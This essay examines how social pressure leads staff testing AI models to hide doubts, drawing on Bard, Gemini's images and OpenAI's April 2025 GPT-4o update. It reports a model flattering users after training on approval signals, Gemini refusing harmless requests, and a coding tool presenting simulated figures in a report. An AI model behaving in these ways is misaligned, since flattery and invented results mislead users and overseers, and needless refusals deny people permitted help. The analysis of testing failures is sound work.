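# Preference falsification in internal testing of AI models

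## What internal testing is and how its feedback can mislead

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff test it and report faults. Their reports help managers decide whether the model is ready. Most faults are easy to report, but some are socially risky to raise because doing so also means criticising a company policy, a senior colleague's project or a promised launch date. A tester in that position may claim to be satisfied. This is preference falsification, which means expressing a preference other than the one a person privately holds because of perceived social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987). If enough testers do it, managers receive reports that are more favourable than the testers' real opinions, and may launch the model because of them.

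There is little public evidence on how often preference falsification happens at AI companies. Much of it comes from journalists' interviews with staff and companies' explanations of their own failures. People who seem afraid to speak up also sometimes turn out to have kept quiet for more ordinary reasons.

### How a company checks a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's testing procedure as of that May, just after it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI runs each new model through offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions to score it on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also spend a good deal of time talking with the model, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to catch problems the scores miss. These staff know the company's Model Spec (its published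 description of how its models should behave) very well, but they are still judging how the model feels to use.

Safety evaluations mainly check whether a malicious user could do harm with the model, but also how it answers when somebody asks about suicide or health. A bad result can block the release. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also looks for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and commissions red teaming, in which staff and outsiders deliberately try to make the model fail. The last step is a small A/B test, in which some real users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

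Unlike a benchmark score, a vibe check, in which testers try a model and report their impressions, depends entirely on people's willingness to speak up. Benchmarks still involve human judgement, because someone has to choose what to measure. In May 2025, vibe checks also carried less formal weight than safety evaluations at OpenAI, which committed to letting such judgements block future launches.

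Many companies add a much wider round called dogfooding, in which staff use their own company's product, usually before release, and report problems. Google did this in February 2023 with Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. According to Business Insider, chief executive Sundar Pichai asked all employees to spend two to four hours on it that week, and testers sent in comments on the quality, safety and "groundedness" of its answers. Fortune (2023) reported that about 80,000 Google staff had tried Bard by the time it opened to the public in March. At Salesforce, the business software company, 75,000 employees use most of its major products in their daily work before any customer does, and they file support tickets when something breaks. Dogfooding is attractive because a workforce of that size will run into situations that no author of a test set thought of.

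### Who reads the reports, and what a tester can lose

Who reads a tester's feedback depends on the channel. A ticket usually goes to the team that built the feature. A post in a company chat reaches colleagues, possibly including the tester's manager. A formal risk review goes to whoever decides on the launch. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal and based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, offers a rare description of such a review. Reviewers at Google wrote a risk evaluation of Bard. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, says she added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business. In all of these channels, the reader may well be someone whose work or plans the feedback criticises.

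The same investigation shows how speaking up can hurt employees. One former employee had asked to work on fairness in machine learning, and said that managers discouraged it to the point where it affected a performance review. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, called the period "a scary time" and said that ethics staff slow everyone else down because they are hired to say that a product is not ready for the public.

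Moorosi worked on AI ethics and the other employee had asked to, so neither case is about trying out a product. An engineer who spends three hours testing Bard has less at stake, and nobody in the Bloomberg account says that a dogfooding report ended a career. But the engineer also has a performance review coming, and a manager whose goodwill decides who gets the next interesting project. The benefit of a fix goes mostly to users, and one report among those of 80,000 people will rarely decide anything, so even a small personal risk can be enough to discourage a candid report.

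### The chain from defect to fix

Five things have to happen before internal testing fixes a defect:

1. A tester meets the defect.
2. The tester recognises it as a defect.
3. The tester says so.
4. Somebody with power over the product hears it.
5. That person acts on it.

Preference falsification breaks this chain only at step 3. The tester has encountered the defect and recognized it, but says nothing or reports that all is well. A failure at any other step needs a different explanation and remedy.

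Testers may never encounter a defect because they differ from customers. *Dogfooding Your Agent Is Not QA* (Pan, 2026) makes this argument about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Staff are expert operators. They learn which prompts to avoid, and they correct the agent's mistakes without much thought, so the agent succeeds more often in internal testing than it does with outsiders. Testers may also encounter a defect without recognizing it. A tester who reads no Arabic cannot tell that the Arabic answers are rude, and one who likes compliments may mistake flattery for good manners.

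It is harder to judge from outside whether a company hears its employees' criticism. In June 2026, 404 Media reported that Google employees were posting dozens of memes a week about the failings of the company's AI tools on an internal message board. One, with more than 400 upvotes, showed the in-house coding tool Jetski admitting that the figures in a report were simulated. *'Sloppenheimer:' Amazon Employees Mock the Company's AI on Slack* (Maiberg, 2026) describes much the same habit at Amazon. These employees are voicing their criticism, but nobody is assigned to deal with a joke on a message board or has to answer it, so a defect can be widely known among engineers without ever entering the process that decides on a release. Google's spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encourages vigorous criticism of its tools and refines them in response, which may well be true for some of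 the complaints.

Google's testers bluntly criticized Bard before its launch, and the company released it anyway. In February 2023 an employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed with it. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled her own team's finding that Bard was not ready. She replied that the decision was not hers alone, and that senior leaders had approved a limited experimental launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers. Some at Google also thought the checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than its competitors. Whoever was right, fear did not stop testers from reporting the problems they saw.

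So "testing missed it" can mean that nobody noticed, that nobody said or that nobody acted, and the number of reports will not settle which. Suppose 1,000 employees try a model and five complain that it lectures users about politics. Perhaps six people ran into the lecturing and minded it, and five of them wrote in. Then the defect is rare and the reporting works well. Or perhaps 300 people minded it and five wrote in. In symbols, the expected number of reports is

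N × P(meet) × P(recognise, given meeting) × P(say, given recognising),

where N is the number of testers. Five reports fix the product and leave each of the three probabilities open.

The steps also affect one another over time. Ethics staff at Google told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile once releasing products came before everything else. They had learned from inaction at step 5 to stop at step 3, without anyone needing to threaten them. *The Demo-to-Dogfood Gap* (2026) describes a faster version, as a typical story rather than a documented case. A feature that got applause as a demo reaches the company chat, and by Wednesday a senior engineer is posting screenshots and asking whether anyone tested it. By Friday the channel is quiet, because the people who would have complained have gone back to their old way of working. A manager who looked only at Friday's channel could mistake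 the silence for a sign that the product had been fixed.

### The terms

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) treats a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference as the one they convey to others. Preference falsification is the choice of a public preference that differs from the private one. For example, a product manager thinks the new assistant needs another month and would vote to wait in a secret ballot, but she says "happy to ship" at the Thursday meeting. The pressure only has to be perceived, so this is falsification even if her director would have welcomed the doubt.

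Kuran distinguishes preference falsification from self-censorship, which is only withholding an opinion. A manager who has doubts about a launch censors herself if she says nothing, but falsifies her preference if she says she is "happy to ship". The distinction is less clear in product testing, because launch teams often treat an empty feedback channel as consent. When everyone knows this, staying silent also communicates approval.

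Knowledge falsification is misrepresenting what one knows, usually to keep a falsified preference believable. When asked why she is happy to ship, the product manager says the odd answers she saw were one-offs, although she saw them every day. This damages testing more than the false preference did, because an engineer can discount a colleague's enthusiasm but will probably take a reported observation at face value and stop looking. One Google employee described to 404 Media pressure to "inflate" estimates of how much longer a project would have taken without AI, which is pressure to misstate facts in support of official enthusiasm for AI.

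Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately doubt something but each believes that the others accept it. For example, eight people might sit through a weekly demo that they all find worthless, while each sees the other seven nodding. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* traces the idea to the social scientists Katz and Allport in the early twentieth century. James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors, whose job is to give an independent opinion, at more than 200 midsized public companies. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary, directors of badly performing companies tended to keep their doubts to themselves when other members voiced none. *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (Westphal and Bednar, 2005) attributes this to directors underestimating how much their colleagues share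 their concerns.

People make this kind of misjudgement even about everyday matters. *COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships* reports a survey of 4,609 workers that asked, among other things, about disclosing one's holiday destination. Respondents' own answers averaged 2.74 on a four-point scale, while their guesses at what most employees think averaged 2.19. The gap was slightly larger among supervisors. Some of the difference may come from respondents adjusting their own answers to look better, but a manager's confidence about what "everyone here" thinks still deserves some suspicion.

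A politically awkward defect is a fault that is socially risky to report because it involves partisan politics, company values, a powerful person or a launch. For example, a bug that makes an assistant mix up invoice numbers is ordinary, but the same bug is politically awkward if it appears in a demo that the head of sales will give on Monday.

### Silence for other reasons

A tester may not report a behaviour because it does not bother them, or because the report form takes twenty minutes and they have a deadline. Pan's staff swap workarounds in private messages instead of filing bugs because it is quicker, not because they are afraid. Treating these cases as hidden dissent would be a mistake and would irritate the staff concerned.

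A thought experiment can distinguish indifferent testers, busy testers and preference falsifiers. Every tester fills in a five-second slip on whether the model's behaviour is acceptable for release, once under their own name and once in secret. The indifferent tester answers yes both times and means it. The busy tester answers no both times, since objecting now takes almost no time. Only the falsifier answers yes under their own name and no in secret.

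Tact is a harder case, because Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* counts it as preference falsification when a dinner guest praises food he finds bland, and much ordinary politeness fits that definition. For testing, the useful distinction is between softening the wording of a judgment and changing the judgment itself. A tester who writes "I wonder whether the tone is a little warm for a medical question" has reported the problem tactfully, and a competent reader will act on it. "Lovely tone!" is a false report if the tester found the tone creepy, even if they meant it kindly.

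Sabry Tozin, a vice president at LinkedIn, recommends testing products on employees first. According to Fortune (2024), this is because colleagues are more willing than customers to say what does not work. That is plausible for ordinary bugs, because staff know whom to tell and want the product to succeed. But we can infer little from it about defects that are awkward to report, and an executive is badly placed to see what colleagues hold back.

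### What counts as political

Office politics can make a defect awkward to deal with even when party and ideology aren't involved. *The Demo-to-Dogfood Gap* describes a failing feature that stays on the launch calendar because nobody has the political capital to cancel it. When a defect touches on party politics, a tester who reports it may also seem to be taking a side. Examples include a model that treats one party's politicians more harshly than the other's, or one that applies a diversity policy clumsily, as Google's Gemini did in its images of people in 2024.

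Direct evidence on how often people at AI companies hide such views is lacking. Econlib reports on a study of 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, in which 88 percent said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did, to succeed socially or academically. That figure includes students who pretended only once, and employees may behave differently. The interviews were also confidential rather than anonymous, so students may have adjusted their answers to suit the interviewer. The study makes it reasonable to worry that people in a young, educated workforce also hide their views, but it doesn't show how often they do.

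Which opinions are risky to voice depends on the company and the audience. Testers may hesitate to report that a model refuses harmless requests if their company is proud of its caution, or that its answers are cruel if the company sells it as unfiltered. Google staff shared memes mocking Jetski in front of hundreds of colleagues but were not permitted to show them to the press.

The opinions people feel they must hide also change over time. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, recalls people recently telling him that they had never liked diversity, equity and inclusion programmes but could not say so until now. In an interview with Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran describes a movement in Turkey that let religious people speak openly, then created new pressures of its own once it held power. Such changes can happen faster in companies than in countries.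 Until late 2022 Google was cautious about releasing chatbots, and some employees who wanted them out sooner blamed the company's public commitment to ethics for the delay. In December 2022 its leadership declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and staff responsible for safety and ethics were soon told not to get in the way. Within a few months, the view that a chatbot was not ready had gone from being the company's own position to being treated as an obstacle.

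## Finding out why testing missed a defect: Gemini's images and GPT-4o's flattery

When a faulty model reaches the public, outsiders can usually tell only that testing failed, but the company also has the test logs, bug reports and staff messages from before the launch. A review should use these records to work out whether the failure was in finding, reporting or fixing the defect. If managers ignored the testers' warnings, hiring more testers is unlikely to help much.

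### How to run the review

Reviewers should start by describing the defect as a tester would have seen it, including the prompts that produce it. They should also note the launch date, because evidence from before that date is much more reliable than later evidence. Once the press has reported a failure, a tester who felt slightly uneasy may sincerely remember having been sure, and an executive who skimmed a warning may not remember it.

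The next step is to search the bug tracker (including closed tickets), the risk reviews and the team chats for a written warning. If there is one, somebody noticed the defect and reported it, and what remains is to trace who read the warning and who failed to pass it on. Launch minutes show whether the people who made the decision had received it. Comparing drafts of the risk review with the final version can show whether a manager softened the warning before passing it up.

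If no warning turns up, the reviewers search the test logs for conversations in which the defect appeared. They should also check which version each tester had and rerun the old prompts on the version that shipped. If nobody triggered the defect, the testing was too narrow, and testers more willing to speak up would not have helped. If the defect appears in the logs, the reviewers need to talk to the people who saw it.

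Somebody outside the testers' reporting line should hold these interviews and keep names out of any report to management. It helps to show testers their own logged conversations and ask what they thought of them before explaining what the review is about. A tester who rated the answer highly and still thinks it looks fine probably didn't recognise the defect. One who sent a friend a screenshot with a rude comment at the time did recognise it, and the interviewer then has to ask why they didn't report it. They may have been afraid to, or the form may have taken twenty minutes to fill in.

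| Failure | Evidence for it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed | The logs contain no such output, or testers saw it and thought it fine in private too | Testers disliked it and gave it a good rating to stay out of trouble |
| Nobody said | The logs contain the output and private messages contain complaints, but there is no ticket or review comment | Somebody filed a ticket, and a colleague closed it as a duplicate |
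| Nobody acted | A dated warning exists, and minutes show that the decision-makers had it | The warning went to a team with no say over the launch |

Outsiders can ask for the same records. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which several former US government technologists wrote about the GPT-4o update, ends with open questions that would suit almost any such case. The questions cover what the company knew about the risk before the launch, who authorised the release, and what score the model needed and what score it got. They also cover which internal reports described the behaviour and what the company did about each report.

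Often more than one step in testing fails. For example, some testers may miss a defect, others may see it and keep quiet, and the few who report it may get no answer. Reviewers should count each group where possible, though estimating how many people kept quiet requires separate methods, such as anonymous surveys.

### Bard: warnings in writing

Google's launch of Bard in March 2023 is the easiest case to classify, because written warnings show that staff noticed the faults and reported them. These warnings include the note begging colleagues not to launch and one tester's description of Bard as "a pathological liar". Another tester reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly end in a crash, and a third that its scuba diving answers could kill, according to the Bloomberg investigation in Insurance Journal.

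How far up the company the reviewers' verdict went is less clear. Gennai says she passed their analysis to senior leaders. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* quotes an anonymous former employee who alleges that Gennai edited the reviewers' responses and sent the product up despite their view that it was unsafe. Gennai defended her decision by saying that Bard was a preview, and Google dismissed the claims as one person's inaccurate account. WIRED later reported that leaders had overruled requests for delay. According to Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), Google replied that no team with a role in approving or blocking a launch had recommended against it.

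Google's reply and Bloomberg's report could both be true. Perhaps the reviewers could advise against the launch but not block it, or perhaps the senior leaders received a list of risks without the conclusion that Bard wasn't ready. A reviewer inside the company could find out which in an afternoon by checking the document's version history.

Reviewers should also find out what standard the product had to meet. In December 2022 Gennai told her group that a score of 80 or 85 percent on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch, while child safety still required 100 percent. When a manager lowers a threshold in a meeting, others can examine and dispute the decision. That is a different failure from a warning that gets lost, even if users get the same product.

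### Gemini: what Google said

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini app, formerly Bard, the ability to create images of people. Within three weeks, users were posting pictures it had made of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. The app also often refused requests for images of white people. Google paused the feature on 22 February, the day after complaints increased sharply, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

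A day later, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave the official explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may want to see more than one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

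This explains how the model went wrong, but not why nobody stopped it. Raghavan's only comment on testing was a promise to do a lot of it before the feature came back. About a week later, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had "definitely messed up" and blamed mostly "not thorough testing", as reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (2024). Chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff in a memo that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes, evaluations and red teaming, as NPR reported in Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*.

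Taken at face value, these remarks mean the failure came at the first step, because testers never encountered the defect. Brin may be right, but insufficient testing is also a more comfortable explanation for executives than an ignored warning, so the logs are worth checking.

Many people found the explanation hard to believe. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted in Stratechery, pointed out that asking for Vikings or ice hockey players is an ordinary use of an image generator. The American Mind's *Are we ready to live in our new digital environment?*, an opinion piece by a former Google employee, argues that somebody in a company of more than 100,000 people must have noticed, and asks why Google's culture rewards silence. But the size of the workforce matters less than how many people tried the image feature before launch and what they typed, and neither Raghavan nor Brin has disclosed either.

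The prompts testers typed may explain much of why they missed the defect. According to Android Authority's summary of the WIRED article, some employees tested an uncensored version of the generator before release and found that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. Testers looking for stereotypes, as these employees were, type in crimes and professions and count a varied set of faces as a pass. They may never think to ask for a pope. If the model grew more cautious over time, people who tried an early version would not have run into the refusals, which may be why testing missed those. Checking the logs could confirm or rule out both guesses.

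### Gemini: what the staff accounts add

The most detailed inside account is Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, an openly partisan article in the online outlet Pirate Wires that describes Google's diversity programmes as lunacy and relies on unnamed employees. Solana explains that when a user asked for a picture, Gemini sent the request to a smaller language model, which rewrote it according to Google's diversity instructions. "Show me an auto mechanic" became a request for an Asian mechanic, a Black female mechanic, a Native American mechanic and so on. Google had trained the rewriter on examples generated by a third model. One person close to the project told him that the team spent about half its engineering hours on this.

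If that is right, ordinary testers would have struggled to predict the failure, because they saw their prompts and the resulting images but not the rewritten requests. An engineer who had read the rewriting instructions could have guessed, without generating any images, what the prompt "a medieval English king" would produce.

Solana offers several reasons why nobody fixed the defect. People close to the project told him that the Gemini team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before launch. He also reports that employees from other teams tried to help, but their efforts were "either lost or ignored". Almost everyone he interviewed used the phrase "culture of fear", and he says this culture is why so few people resisted the company's diversity policies.

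These claims are hard to reconcile. If the team was warned about this defect, someone noticed it and spoke up, so silence alone can't be the explanation. Help that got lost also differs from help that the team ignored, because it never reached anyone who could use it. Fear could still have kept the warnings few or mild, but Solana gives no example of a tester who saw a wrong image and said nothing. He also reports that posts mocking Pichai regularly topped Google's internal meme board, so staff were evidently willing to criticise some things in front of colleagues.

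The individual claims have very different support:

- Google tuned the images for diversity and the tuning misfired. Google confirms this, and Solana's sources agree.
- Testing was inadequate. Brin said so publicly, and the remedies in Pichai's memo point the same way.
- Staff said before launch that images of people were not ready. WIRED's sources and Solana's both support this. According to Android Authority, the testers asked for more time and urged the product team to block images of people altogether.
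- Staff warned about too much diversity in particular. Only Solana reports this, from unnamed people. WIRED's testers feared the opposite error, that the images would be racist.
- Fear stopped people from reporting the defect. Several sources describe fear at Google, but none ties it to a tester of the image feature.

The testimony about fear still deserves some weight because it comes from people with opposed politics. A right-leaning product manager told Solana that he kept his views to himself because he had a career. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, quote a former employee who policed his own words and actions at work every day. Most of their article is about hiring and promotion, though, and their best-known witness, the investor Shaun Maguire, left Google's venture capital arm in 2019 (the firm calls his claims baseless). On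 the other side, a research scientist who left in February 2023 over Google's handling of AI ethics told Bloomberg that anyone who wanted to stay had to "serve the system and not contradict it". Several employees told Bloomberg that Google was policing speech through new rules for internal mailing lists, which it presented as a way to reduce toxicity.

So Google had employees on both sides who thought it was risky to speak candidly. That makes it more likely that some of them held back about Gemini's images, but it can't show how many did or whether a few more reports would have changed the launch.

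### Gemini: the two political readings

Critics on the right read the images as a product of the staff's politics, and they have some evidence. Google chose to tune for diversity, and Gemini's written answers seemed to lean the same way. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in his newsletter Stratechery, lists refusals to help promote meat or write a brief for fossil fuels, and an answer that it was hard to say whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had done more harm. Block and Reingold note that 88 percent of the money Google employees gave to political parties in 2020 went to Democrats.

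On the other reading, Google was correcting a real fault and overshot. Image generators learn from collections in which most people are white and most doctors are men, and they repeat those patterns unless corrected. Google's researchers knew this by 2022, when they withheld a public demo of Imagen, the forerunner of Gemini's image model, over concerns about bias and other harms, according to WSVN. The "rapist" result shows that the problem persisted until shortly before launch. Brin added that the company had not intended its model to lean left and did not fully understand why it did. He also said that ChatGPT and Grok would produce answers that felt far left if people tested them deeply. If he is right, part of the lean comes from something the whole industry shares.

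Both readings can be partly true, since people with strong convictions about fairness can set out to fix a real bias and do it clumsily. The sources disagree about how much power Google's fairness staff had. Solana's sources describe a Responsible AI team that successfully pushed for the diversity system. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business describes reviewers with so little power that product teams could refuse to run the tests they asked for. They agree, though, that teams working on the same product hardly coordinated.

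For a review of the testing, how insiders reacted to the defect matters more than where it came from. Thompson first accused Google of timidity, meaning that it distorted history for fear of bad press. After seeing the model's written answers, he put more weight on culture. He quotes the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who argued that people would rather distort what they see than give up a basic assumption they share with colleagues. A tester in that position would look at an image of a Black Viking and believe the model was working properly. This would not be preference falsification, because the tester's public approval would be sincere. Anonymous reporting wouldn't help either, since testers would give the same approval anonymously.

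Solana reports something similar from after the launch. Several of his sources said the team concluded that the problem was the offensive images of non-white Nazis, and did not see the absence of white people as a fault. If so, the team failed to recognise half the defect even when many people online were pointing it out. The remedy is to use testers with different assumptions, or a test that swaps the group named in a prompt and compares the results, which doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

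Without the logs and the launch minutes, the fairest conclusion is that the failure probably had more than one cause. Testing was probably too narrow. Some staff warned that images of people were not ready, and the launch went ahead. Others may have made matters worse by keeping quiet about their doubts, but the evidence for this is the weakest of the three.

### GPT-4o: a doubt that lost to good numbers

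OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o is better documented, because the company published an account of its mistake and journalists later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how the update came to be released. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In an A/B test with some users, a version known internally as HH did best. People preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

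HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check. The team said that HH felt off, was too eager to keep a conversation going, and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI launched it anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the company could see that HH was flattering users absurdly, and it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

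OpenAI agrees on the main point in its own account. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The evaluations and the A/B test were positive, so the company had to decide whether to hold the update back on the testers' subjective impressions alone. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

So testers noticed something, told their colleagues, and reached the decision-makers, who overruled them. OpenAI doesn't mention fear in its account, and the tone team raised its doubt openly inside the company. Some of the employees who spoke to the New York Times asked for anonymity because they were afraid of losing their jobs, but that fear was about talking to a newspaper.

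The two accounts differ over how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with people, and that some worried more about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's chat system, to discuss the sycophancy problem. Perhaps the team used the word in chat and something vaguer in its formal feedback. In that case the most useful word never reached the decision-makers, and a required field for "what exactly is wrong?" might have kept it in the feedback. If the decision-makers did see the word, they overruled a specific warning about behaviour that OpenAI's own Model Spec discourages. The date of the channel's first message and the text of the team's launch feedback would show which happened.

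A reviewer could also ask the testers what they would have written anonymously. "Slightly off" may have been exactly what they thought, or a polite version of something stronger from people who knew the numbers were good and the launch was close.

### Why the numbers won

The update used a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes reward agreeable answers, so this signal probably pushed the model towards flattering users and weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI then judged the result partly with an A/B test that counted thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and usage. These also measure what users like, so a model that had learned to please them was bound to do well.

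None of the other launch checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) explains why a company would find the decision hard. He estimates that a lab checks about a hundred signals or more before a release, and nearly all of these looked good. AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, so they trust a score over a hunch. Odd-feeling models are also common, and a tester who tries to say what is wrong with one can end up doubting their own judgement. Lambert attributes the flattery to an error in training and measurement, and rejects the theory, popular among some of his colleagues, that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose to keep people hooked.

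That is probably right about the intention, though the measurements were not neutral. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team, according to the New York Times. Warnings had also come from outside the company in March, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a series of strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human had. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it.

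The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, came from late March and was also too flattering. Altman acknowledged this when he publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates. The company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. It had made much the same trade before, but this time it was fully aware of the flattery.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

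In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and give feedback before release.

Outsiders have had little to check this against. In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged any independent verification. GPT-5, released in August, flattered users less and pushed back more against delusional ideas. This shows that the company worked on the fault, but not how it decides when testers' judgments conflict with the metrics. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal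 of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Such a goal gives the company more reason to favor metrics over testers' judgments, as it did in April.

The release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 looked like a test of the promise. Altman had just declared a "code red" over competition from Google. According to *When Speed Beats Perfection* (Garner, 2025), some employees reportedly argued that the model needed more time, and managers overruled them. Garner is a commentator repeating other people's reporting, and he doesn't say why the employees wanted more time. If they wanted higher benchmark scores, the promise didn't apply. An OpenAI executive told Fortune (2025) that the code red wasn't the reason the model came out that week, and that the company had been building it for many months. OpenAI also said that "Alpha customers" had been helping to test it, which sounds somewhat like the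 promised alpha phase.

None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise or identifies a launch it stopped because testers had a bad feeling. Such a decision might never become public, since companies rarely announce the models they hold back. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing, for each major release, whether its behaviour testers approved and, if not, who overruled them.

### Weighing a doubt against good metrics

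A company can't stop a launch every time someone has a bad feeling, but it can ask whether the metrics would look any different if the testers were right. OpenAI seems not to have asked this in April 2025. A good score is evidence against a doubt only to the extent that the score would have been worse if the doubt were justified. Users like flattery, so a high approval rating was no evidence against the suspicion that HH flattered them.

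Sometimes the metric does measure what the doubter was worried about. Android Authority relays a story about AI-written forecasts in Google's weather app for Pixel phones. Before launch, an engineer asked whether users needed them, since the existing graphics held the same information. A senior director ordered a test, and 90 percent of the people who responded gave the summaries a thumbs-up. These ratings are decent evidence about whether people wanted the feature, which was the engineer's doubt, but would have been poor evidence about whether the forecasts were accurate.

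A vague warning can be useful even if most such warnings are wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 of 2,000 updates have a serious behavioural fault. Testers flag 60 of the faulty updates and 285 of the 1,900 sound ones by saying "this feels off", so most of their warnings are false alarms. But a flagged update has about a 17 percent chance of being faulty (60 in 345), compared with about 2.4 percent for an unflagged one.

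Now suppose that a week's delay costs 1 unit, that releasing a faulty update costs 20, and that an extra week of testing finds and fixes the fault 60 percent of the time. Delay is worth it when

p × q × H > D,

where p is the probability of a fault, q the chance that the extra testing fixes it, H the cost of a faulty release and D the cost of the delay. For a flagged update the left side is 0.17 × 0.6 × 20, or about 2.1, so the company should wait. For an unflagged one it is about 0.3, so the company should launch. The break-even point is a probability of 8.3 percent.

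A good A/B result changes this only if the test can detect the fault. If the test would have caught half of the faulty updates and passed all the sound ones, a good result lowers the probability that a flagged update is faulty to 30 in 315, or 9.5 percent, and the decision becomes close. If users enjoy the fault, the test can't detect it, and the probability stays at 17 percent even when the ratings are high.

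The testers' record matters just as much. If they complained about 90 percent of faulty updates and 80 percent of sound ones, a complaint would raise the probability of a fault only from 5 percent to 5.6 percent, and the company should launch. This is a reason to write down every vibe check before the launch and compare it later with what happened. Without those records, executives and testers have to rely on memory when they disagree about how often the testers complain and how often they are right.

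H is the hardest number to choose. A company will count the rollback and the embarrassment, which in Google's case came with a $90 billion fall in its parent company's market value, by Quiroz-Gutierrez's figure. But users may suffer much of the harm. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so harm to one in a million would mean 500 people. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Nobody can attribute these cases to HH, which lasted only a few days, but they suggest how badly a flattering model can affect somebody vulnerable. If H is 100 units instead of 20, the break-even probability falls to 1.7 percent, and the extra week becomes worthwhile even when no tester has complained.

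A cheaper option than waiting a week is to ask the uneasy testers for the ten conversations that bothered them most, and have colleagues compare the old and new versions on those prompts without knowing which is which. In the example, a day of this costs about 0.14 units, and it still saves about 1 unit if it finds and fixes the fault only three times in ten. It also lets the testers replace "slightly off" with a description that somebody can check. At OpenAI, a day spent on that Slack channel might have been enough.

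## How social pressure turns private doubts into silence

The OpenAI staff who tested HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, told their colleagues that it felt off. Other testers might have said nothing, and Kuran's theory of preference falsification tries to explain when people stay silent. He developed it in articles from 1987 and 1989 and in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. He was writing about open votes, revolutions, the Indian caste system and affirmative action, so some of his assumptions need changing to fit a company.

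### What a tester weighs

In the book, Kuran says three things affect which opinion a person voices. Intrinsic utility is the value she gets from the outcome, which for a tester means a better model. Reputational utility comes from how other people react to what she says. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what she really thinks, which is high for people who hate bowing to pressure.

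Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, illustrates preference falsification with a scale from 0 to 100. Someone wants the outcome to be 30 and would feel honest saying so, but other people would react best if he said 70. He might say 30 if he cares little about his reputation, or 70 if he cares little about honesty and doubts he can affect the result. Most likely he picks a number in between. A tester who would privately give a model 3 out of 10 but enters 5 on the form is doing much the same.

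In the 1989 article, Kuran leaves intrinsic utility out of the calculation. People still care about the outcome, but one person's stated opinion is very unlikely to change it.

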